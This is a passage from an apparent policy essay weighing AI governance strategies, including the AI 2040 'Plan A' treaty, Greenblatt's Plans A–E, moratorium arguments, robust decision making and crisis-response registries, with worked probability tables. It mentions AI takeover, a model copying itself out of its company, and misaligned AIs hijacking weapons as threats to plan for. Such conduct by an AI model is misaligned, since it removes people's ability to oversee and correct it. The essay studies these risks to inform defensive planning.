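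Even complete destruction would not restore the old situation, because published algorithms would still be known. The world would keep what it had learned about alignment, but Davidson worries that China would also have caught up with American methods.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly. If that went badly, countries could build more data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to tear down any they had already built. The drawback is that limiting chips could lead to small, efficient models that don't reason in readable words, which are probably less safe than large ones that do. A contributor to the scenario prefers a similar variant, with heavy limits on the supply of chips, and thinks it could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many futures.

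The critics therefore disagree about what to restrict. The reader who feared an efficient algorithm would object to Davidson's version even more than to the original. MIRI's treaty would restrict both chips and research, but would need more agreement and more enforcement.

### Plan S and other objections

Plan S is close to MIRI's halt. The authors are sympathetic to it and say, in passages quoted by hardlyworking1, that the choice depends on how stable the deal is and whether stronger AI would help with safety. They fear that even a well-run Plan S would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so". This is a weak reason to prefer Plan A, because its deal also has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A stronger reason is that Plan A would achieve more in the time available, if AI can do the alignment research.

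Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that it can. He predicts in Mowshowitz's collection that people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He hopes trying it would produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

Thomas Larsen, who led the work on the scenario, says building the extra data centres would be worthwhile only if scaling up quickly has a large benefit, verification is reliable, and the chips can be reliably destroyed. hardlyworking1 notes that the argument for building them fails if any of these is false. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, there is a 51% chance that all three are, so the choice between Plan A and a version with fewer chips is close to even.

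Other critics doubt that the plan would work politically. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new technique, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree. The essay argues that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without clearer rules. Kokotajlo replied that his group would welcome a better procedure, and that even the loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

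The same essay questions whether China would want a deal. The US is perhaps eight months ahead in AI, but China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not expect to lose. Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but said it would strengthen America's. The US may also be unwilling to give up its lead, and the two countries might then never agree on terms.

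The plan also puts privacy at risk. If nearly all AI runs in monitored data centres, governments could read much of what people ask it. The plan allows some services to keep no records, but by the essay's calculation, these would get only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Kokotajlo thinks every alternative except Plan S would make surveillance worse, and says the plan could still work if much more AI use were private.

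### What is Plan A worth?

The authors give the world a 5–20% chance of adopting Plan A, which implies only a 4–17% chance of both adopting it and avoiding total catastrophe. The second figure is the wrong measure of the plan's worth because it counts every future without the plan as a failure and credits the plan with futures that would have gone well anyway.

A better measure compares the plan with its fallback, meaning whatever the world would do instead. Let a be the chance of adoption and q the chance that the fallback avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe under the plan itself at about 0.85, so the overall chance is:

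(a × 0.85) + ((1 − a) × q) = q + a × (0.85 − q)

The plan therefore adds a × (0.85 − q). In percentage points:

| Chance that the fallback avoids catastrophe (q) | Gain if adoption has a 5% chance | Gain if adoption has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.75 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −1 |

Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI under present conditions, which suggests a q below 0.5. Tabarrok and Naam would presumably put q above 0.85, in which case adopting the plan does harm. They can therefore accept all the figures for Plan A and still oppose it, because the disagreement is about the fallback.

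The product can also rank plans in the wrong order. Suppose q is 0.5 and Plan A has a 10% chance of adoption. A mild transparency law has a 90% chance of passing, but would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe only to 0.52. The law has the higher product, 47% compared with 8.5% for Plan A, but Plan A adds more to the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, 3.5 percentage points compared with 1.8.

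The chance of adoption can change with events. According to Lawfare's host, the hack of Hugging Face led Kokotajlo to raise the odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Campaigners should count only the increase in the chance of adoption that they cause, since the plan might be adopted without them. If q, the chance of success without the plan, is 0.5, raising the chance of adoption from 10% to 12% adds 0.7 percentage points to the overall chance of success. The estimate of q should also be based on the futures in which adoption is possible, because governments capable of agreeing on Plan A might well have done something else sensible. If their fallback would have succeeded with probability 0.65, a 10% chance of adoption adds only 2 points instead of 3.5.

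The 0.85 also needs checking. The paper gives the deal a 52% chance of staying in good order for ten years. Even if every such deal avoided catastrophe, the rest would have to avoid it 69% of the time for the total to reach 0.85. That is possible, since some of the rest would only be impaired and others might collapse after most of the work was done. But it is hard to believe if a collapse returns the world to a race that usually ends badly. If deals that hold avoid catastrophe 95% of the time and the rest 50%, the total is 0.73. If Davidson is right about the unused chips, and the rest avoid catastrophe only 30% of the time, the total is 0.64. At 0.64, with q at 0.5 and a 10% chance of adoption, the plan's gain falls from 3.5 percentage points to 1.4.

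The formula also leaves out the harm the plan would do if superintelligence were not coming soon. Mowshowitz, who does expect it soon, says that adopting something this disruptive would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Buterin is unsure whether it is. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to slowing down. Sceptics could accept because they think the signs will never appear, and worried people because they think they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed several red lines with little hesitation.

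## Which strategies still help when coordination or restraint fails?

Good security, outside testing, cheap safety methods and preparation for a crisis should help whether or not governments and companies cooperate. Campaigning for a treaty or racing for a lead is a bigger gamble, because its value depends on what others do. Nobody knows whether governments and companies will cooperate, so planners need a way to compare strategies without knowing.

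### Comparing strategies when the branch is unknown

Suppose that the future has three possible branches. In one, the US and China could agree on a treaty. In another, governments fail to agree but the leading companies hold back anyway. In the last, neither happens. A funder can spend its whole budget on a treaty campaign, spend it all on safety work inside companies, or divide it between the two. These are invented chances of avoiding catastrophe:

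| Strategy | Treaty possible | Only company restraint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty campaign | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Company safety work | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mix of the two | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the usual first step, which is to discard any dominated option, meaning one that some other option at least matches in every branch and beats in at least one. None of the options here is dominated. The campaign is best if a treaty is possible, safety work is best if only companies hold back, and the mix beats each of them in at least one branch. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable methods for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one.

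Someone willing to put probabilities on the branches can calculate a strategy's expected value by multiplying its chance of success in each branch by the probability of that branch and adding the results. If the branches are equally likely, the expected value is 0.40 for the campaign, 0.43 for safety work and 0.47 for the mix. If the treaty branch has a 10% chance, the restraint branch 30% and the last branch 60%, safety work is slightly ahead at 0.35, compared with 0.34 for the mix and 0.23 for the campaign. The campaign comes first only if the treaty branch has more than a 50% chance. Plan A gives its own deal a 5–20% chance, though a less ambitious treaty would be more likely.

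Minimax regret needs no probabilities. A strategy's regret in a branch is how far it falls short of the best strategy there, and the rule picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest:

| Strategy | Treaty possible | Only company restraint | Neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty campaign | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Company safety work | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mix of the two | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

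The mix wins clearly, but the rule does not always favour the middle course. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used the rule to rank climate policies across 100 model structures from the published literature, and the rule favoured cutting emissions faster.

A more pessimistic rule, max-min, compares strategies only by their worst results. Safety work and the mix both score 0.2 under this rule, although the mix does much better if a treaty is possible. Max-min often leads to choices that are too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics.

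Minimax regret has faults too. It gives a branch with a 1% chance the same weight as one with a 60% chance, and its recommendation can change when somebody adds an option nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth strategy relies entirely on one careful company and has chances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Its largest regret is 0.7, the worst of the four, but it raises the best result in the restraint branch to 0.9. This raises the mix's largest regret to 0.4, so safety work, at 0.3, becomes the choice. The list should therefore contain only strategies that somebody could carry out.

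The mix also looks good only because dividing the budget lowers the chance of success so little in this example. If half a campaign and half a safety programme each achieve much less, the mix's chances of success might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its largest regret is then 0.3, no better than the others. Safety work would also dominate the mix, matching it if a treaty is possible and beating it in every other branch, so the funder should drop the mix. The mix keeps its advantage in regret as long as splitting the budget lowers its chance of success by less than 0.2 in every branch.

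So far the probabilities of the branches have been fixed, but a treaty campaign is partly an attempt to change them. Suppose that, for the funder who gave the three branches 10%, 30% and 60%, a full campaign would raise the treaty branch to 20% and half a campaign would raise it to 15%, in both cases by making the last branch less likely. The original mix then scores 0.365, ahead of safety work at 0.35 and the full campaign at 0.30.

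### Robust decision making

RAND developed another approach, robust decision making, for what it calls deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how likely outcomes are or how actions lead to them. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), analysts use it to help with plans for water, energy and coastal protection. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

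Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of war. In 1982, as a British fleet set off for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fight with Argentina would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. Supporters of robust decision making think the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a model that could not predict the war might still have helped the British decide which forces to send.

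An early book on the method, RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recommends considering many scenarios, looking for robust strategies, letting strategies adapt, and having people and computers explore the possibilities together. Analysts run a proposed strategy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what its failures have in common. They change the strategy to deal with those failures and test it again.

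One early application compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for low-emission technology. The analysts generated 1,611 possible futures from a model with 30 uncertain inputs, keeping only futures that fitted the record of the previous fifty years. The tax alone did slightly better where new technology spread easily or climate damage was low, and the combination did better elsewhere. A computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion found none.

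A small version of the same test also works on the funder's table. There are 66 ways to divide the probability among the three branches in steps of ten percentage points. The mix has the highest expected value in 26 of them, safety work in 22 and the campaign in 12, with ties for first place in the other six. Robustness depends more on how often a strategy comes close to the best. The mix is within 0.05 of the best expected value in 55 of the 66 cases, compared with 42 for safety work and 27 for the campaign. In the other 11 cases, the treaty branch or the restraint branch has at least a 60% chance. The mix is therefore a good choice for a funder who is unsure which branch will occur, but a poorer one for a funder with strong evidence.

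If neither governments nor companies cooperate, none of the three strategies has better than a 0.2 chance of success. If the probability of that case is 60%, a new measure that raised the chance of success in it from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.06 to the overall chance. Choosing correctly between safety work and the mix would add only 0.01. The funder should spend less time ranking the existing strategies and more time looking for one that works when nobody cooperates.

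AI planners lack the decades of data that climate analysts could check their model against. They have to invent both the branches and the numbers, so for them the method is better at finding a strategy's weak points than at measuring how robust it is.

### What to do at each level of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. His first four plans roughly match the options with the same letters in *AI 2040*, and he adds a fifth for a world that makes almost no effort.

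| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | Recommended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety research while AI develops slowly |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
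| D | A small team inside a company | A little computing power | Get useful research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Build political will |

A handoff means letting AIs take over nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, along with the strategic decisions. Under Plan C, a company would hand off because its rivals were about to catch up, whether or not it had finished checking its AIs.

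Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Some of that gap is probably due to the kind of world that could adopt Plan A rather than to the plan itself. He still advises people to concentrate on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

That advice makes sense if Plans C and D are much more likely than Plan A. Suppose Plan C has a 25% chance of being the plan the world follows and Plan A has a 5% chance. A project that cuts the risk by two percentage points under Plan C lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points, while the same cut under Plan A lowers it by 0.1 points.

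Moving the world to a better plan could be worth more than either project. Suppose a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely. If the difference in risk between them came entirely from the plans, the campaign would lower overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plans C and D together cover half of all futures, work on them would have to cut the risk in those futures by about 1.4 points to match that. If only half of the difference came from the plans, a cut of 0.7 points would be enough.

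Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen include both kinds of work in their roadmap for Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that they want the leading company to use AI labour to buy time. The AIs could develop technology for verifying an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers that might persuade governments to move to Plan A or B. Greenblatt and Larsen think a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and they expect companies in practice to do something much less sensible than the plan.

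Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a more drastic option, in which the leading company stops improving its models, lets rivals overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety research to give to whoever takes the lead. This sacrifice would signal that the company took the danger seriously. The plan would do little good if the new leader ignored the research, and Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would probably refuse to try it.

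### How hard is alignment, and how much time is left?

Planners are unsure about political will, and also about how hard alignment is and how long it will take to build AI that can replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. In 2024, a group of governance researchers compared three strategies across different answers to the last two questions. Cooperative development uses national and international rules to favour trustworthy developers, who build defences before dangerous systems spread. Under strategic advantage, the US or a small coalition takes control of development and tries to win the race. A moratorium stops or greatly slows the development of advanced AI everywhere.

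| How hard alignment is | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods are enough | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate: experimental methods, such as interpretability, are enough | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strong institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
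| Hard: it needs entirely new methods, or is impossible | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

If the time left is extremely short, the researchers prefer a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Their comparison assumes all three strategies are possible and otherwise equally attractive, though they think a moratorium would be the hardest to get governments to adopt.

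They also compare how easily a country could change course. A country can switch from cooperative development to either of the other strategies. Strategic advantage is hard to abandon, since arms races are difficult to de-escalate and rivals would have little reason to trust the country that started one. This is a good argument for starting with cooperative development when the difficulty of alignment is unknown.

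One reader objected that cooperative development is best only if one is almost certain that alignment is easy. The reader argued that even a modest chance that it is hard favours a moratorium, because misalignment would be much worse than delay. Suppose cooperative development avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95 if alignment is easy and 0.2 if it is hard, while a moratorium does so with probability 0.9 either way. The moratorium is better if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds about 7%.

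One of the researchers replied that a country can try for a moratorium without getting one. A half-successful moratorium might slow the most careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of holding, and a failed attempt leaves a 0.7 chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe after an attempt is then 0.76 in the easy case and 0.34 in the hard one, so an attempt beats cooperative development only if alignment has more than about a 58% chance of being hard. Under minimax regret, a moratorium that is certain to hold is a better choice than cooperative development, but an attempt that will probably fail is a worse one.

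*AI pause will likely backfire* also challenges the 0.9. It argues that a global pause is unlikely to achieve its aims, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. If a moratorium that was certain to hold had only a 0.6 chance of avoiding both kinds of disaster, it would be justified if the chance that alignment is hard were above 47%.

The researchers accepted that a full calculation, which assigned probabilities to difficulty and time, would probably favour a moratorium more than their comparison does. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely a moratorium is to hold and how much harm a failed one would do.

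### Measures that help in most branches

Some measures do not depend on settling these arguments, and several resemble items in Karnofsky's playbook. The entries below are judgments about how each measure would help:

| Measure | Treaty possible | Only company restraint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops outsiders from using stolen models to get round the deal | Protects the lead that pays for slowing down | Keeps dangerous models from terrorists for longer |
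| Outside evaluation | Provides trained inspectors and tested methods | Lets companies see that rivals are holding back | May alert governments to a danger |
| Transparency about risks and incidents | Makes cheating harder to hide | Helps companies match one another's precautions | Helps outsiders prepare |
| Capacity to halt | Enforces the deal | Backs up companies' promises | Helps only if somebody decides to use it in time |
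| Cheap safety methods, ready for use | Give researchers a head start | Suit a company with only months to spare | Suit a small team with little support |
| Crisis preparation | Speeds up the response to violations | Limits the damage from accidents | Limits the damage from accidents |

Model weights are the numbers a company gets from training a model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Protecting them helps in nearly every scenario, but Greenblatt and Larsen describe an exception. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models and methods, American companies that agreed to slow down would slow China as well, so they would lose almost none of their lead. Better security would remove that advantage. This is still a poor reason to leave models unprotected, because terrorists might steal them too, and China's own research might improve.

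Outside evaluation is weakest when companies won't restrain themselves, which is when planners would most like to have it. Such a company may also refuse to let evaluators in, or withhold what they most need to see. Evaluation would help more then if the law gave evaluators access, as the EU's rules already do for models on the European market.

The capacity to halt AI development is valuable even while nobody wants to use it. Suppose neither governments nor companies are cooperating, but there is a 20% chance that an accident will change their minds while there is still time to stop. If the necessary monitoring and legal powers take two years to build, they may need to exist before the accident. If a halt would then raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.6, having those powers ready adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, to that chance in the scenario where the other strategies do worst.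 A government could also use the same powers to suppress its rivals' AI and keep its own, so the controls need outside supervision from the start.

Safety methods have to be ready to use and require few resources. A company with a three-month lead cannot spend six months developing a method, and a small Plan D team cannot use one that needs a large share of the company's computing power. Researchers who want to help in the worst scenarios should test their methods on current models and make them easy for others to adopt. A method that needs years of further study before it works would mainly help under Plan A or B.

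### Preparing for a crisis

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Even if safeguards had a 99% chance of preventing a serious incident each year, the chance of at least one incident over twenty years would be about 18%.

Companies already publish thresholds at which they will take stricter precautions. Mengesha wants them to also explain how they would reach a decision after a warning. Otherwise, organisations that depend on one another may have to discuss their plans for the first time during an emergency. Existing policies also lack clear responses to incidents that cross categories, such as a model that copies itself outside the company but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables safety systems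 in a biology laboratory.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for each scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the library after drills and real incidents. It could keep the most sensitive answers private.

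Other fields have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. But these arrangements took decades to develop and deal with dangers that are easier to classify. AI incidents may move faster, and people may disagree about whether one has happened.

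The registry suits cases where coordination or restraint fails, because the participants don't have to agree on how likely a disaster is. A company that thinks an AI escape is very unlikely can still say what it would do if it happened. A single country could also run the registry without a treaty. Knowing one another's plans might also make it easier to cooperate before a disaster. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When the players didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate.

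Companies have little reason to join voluntarily, because everyone benefits from a good crisis plan while the company that writes it gives up time, money and flexibility. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and having companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Without such penalties, companies could abandon a filed plan as easily as a promise to pause.

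Crisis preparation helps only when a disaster leaves somebody able to respond, so it would do nothing about a takeover that succeeds at once. Mengesha accepts that prevention should remain the priority for risks to humanity's existence, and argues only that extra effort may now achieve more in preparation than in prevention.

### Measures that help in one branch and harm in another

Racing for a lead helps only if the winner uses the lead carefully, and it may destroy the chance of a treaty. Suppose racing raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.40 to 0.50 if the winner will be careful, but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50 if a treaty is possible and from 0.20 to 0.15 if the winner will be careless. Racing then lowers the chance by at most 0.20, while not racing gives up at most 0.10. Racing improves the expected chance only if the careful-winner case is more than twice as likely as the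 treaty case, and it must be more likely still if the winner might be careless.

Developing weapons with AI has a similar problem. Greenblatt and Larsen mention missiles and drones aimed at data centres as a way for a leading country to gain time without starting an intelligence explosion. They acknowledge that if that country's AIs are misaligned, the AIs could hijack these weapons.

Publishing training methods can do harm if there is no treaty, because the least careful developer can copy the best ones. Under a treaty like Plan A, publishing them helps inspectors notice cheating and lets outside researchers look for dangers. Reports on accidents and safety tests usually give rivals much less help, so a planner who doesn't know whether there will be a treaty can publish those first and wait to publish detailed methods until there is one.

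Chips that pile up during a slowdown could make a later race faster. The blog post *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses an especially harmful case, in which a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion but a collapsed deal could cause one. The post expresses doubt that speed is a major cause of the risk, and predicts that the outcome will depend partly on what people know about alignment by then, which a slowdown should have improved.

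Planners can sometimes separate the helpful part of a measure from the harmful part, as with transparency. Where they can't, as with racing, they need good evidence about which branch they are in before they start, and even stronger evidence if the measure is hard to undo.

### Concentrate on one strategy or spread the effort?

The strongest reason to concentrate on one strategy is that half the effort may achieve much less than half the result. Suppose a treaty campaign achieves nothing until it has $60 million, because it needs experts, diplomats and public support all at once. A funder with $100 million who gives it $50 million wastes that money. Some strategies also undermine each other. A group that publicly demands a halt will find it harder to win the trust of the companies whose safety work it wants to support.

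Concentrating on an unlikely scenario can also be reasonable. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on Plan A, which it considers unlikely but "plausible enough to aim for". If a political opening appears suddenly, governments will probably have no time to design a verification system and will use whatever someone has already worked out. A detailed plan for a scenario with a 10% chance could therefore achieve more than another paper on a problem that hundreds of people are already studying.

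The case for spreading money across strategies is strongest when each extra dollar spent on one strategy achieves less than the last. A company's first few security engineers may fix its worst weaknesses, leaving little for the hundredth to do. Spreading money also protects against being wrong about which scenario will occur, as Dickens argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. Even a partial backup helps if it doesn't depend on cooperation from the same people as the main plan.

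Much of the conflict between concentrating and spreading effort disappears if each group concentrates on one strategy while the field as a whole covers several. One group can work only on a treaty, for example, and another only on crisis plans. But somebody has to notice which strategies are short of people, or most groups may choose the same popular one.

A funder can also combine the two through timing. If the funder in the first example thought the three branches equally likely, its best fixed choice was the mix, with an average chance of success of 0.47. If it could learn the branch before spending anything and then choose the best strategy for it, the average would rise to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.53. Waiting for that information would therefore be worthwhile if the delay reduced the chance of success by less than about 0.07. The reduction would be far larger if dangerous AI arrived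 while the funder was still waiting for perfect information, but a funder could commit part of the budget now and keep the rest until the evidence improves.

Robust decision making uses signposts, which are events that planners choose in advance along with a response to each. If the United States and China agreed to admit inspectors to even one data centre, planners might release the rest of the money for a treaty campaign. If a leading company made a costly delay, they might move staff from Plan D work to Plan C. If neither happened by a fixed date, the reserve could go to crisis preparation and to methods that a small team can use without outside help.
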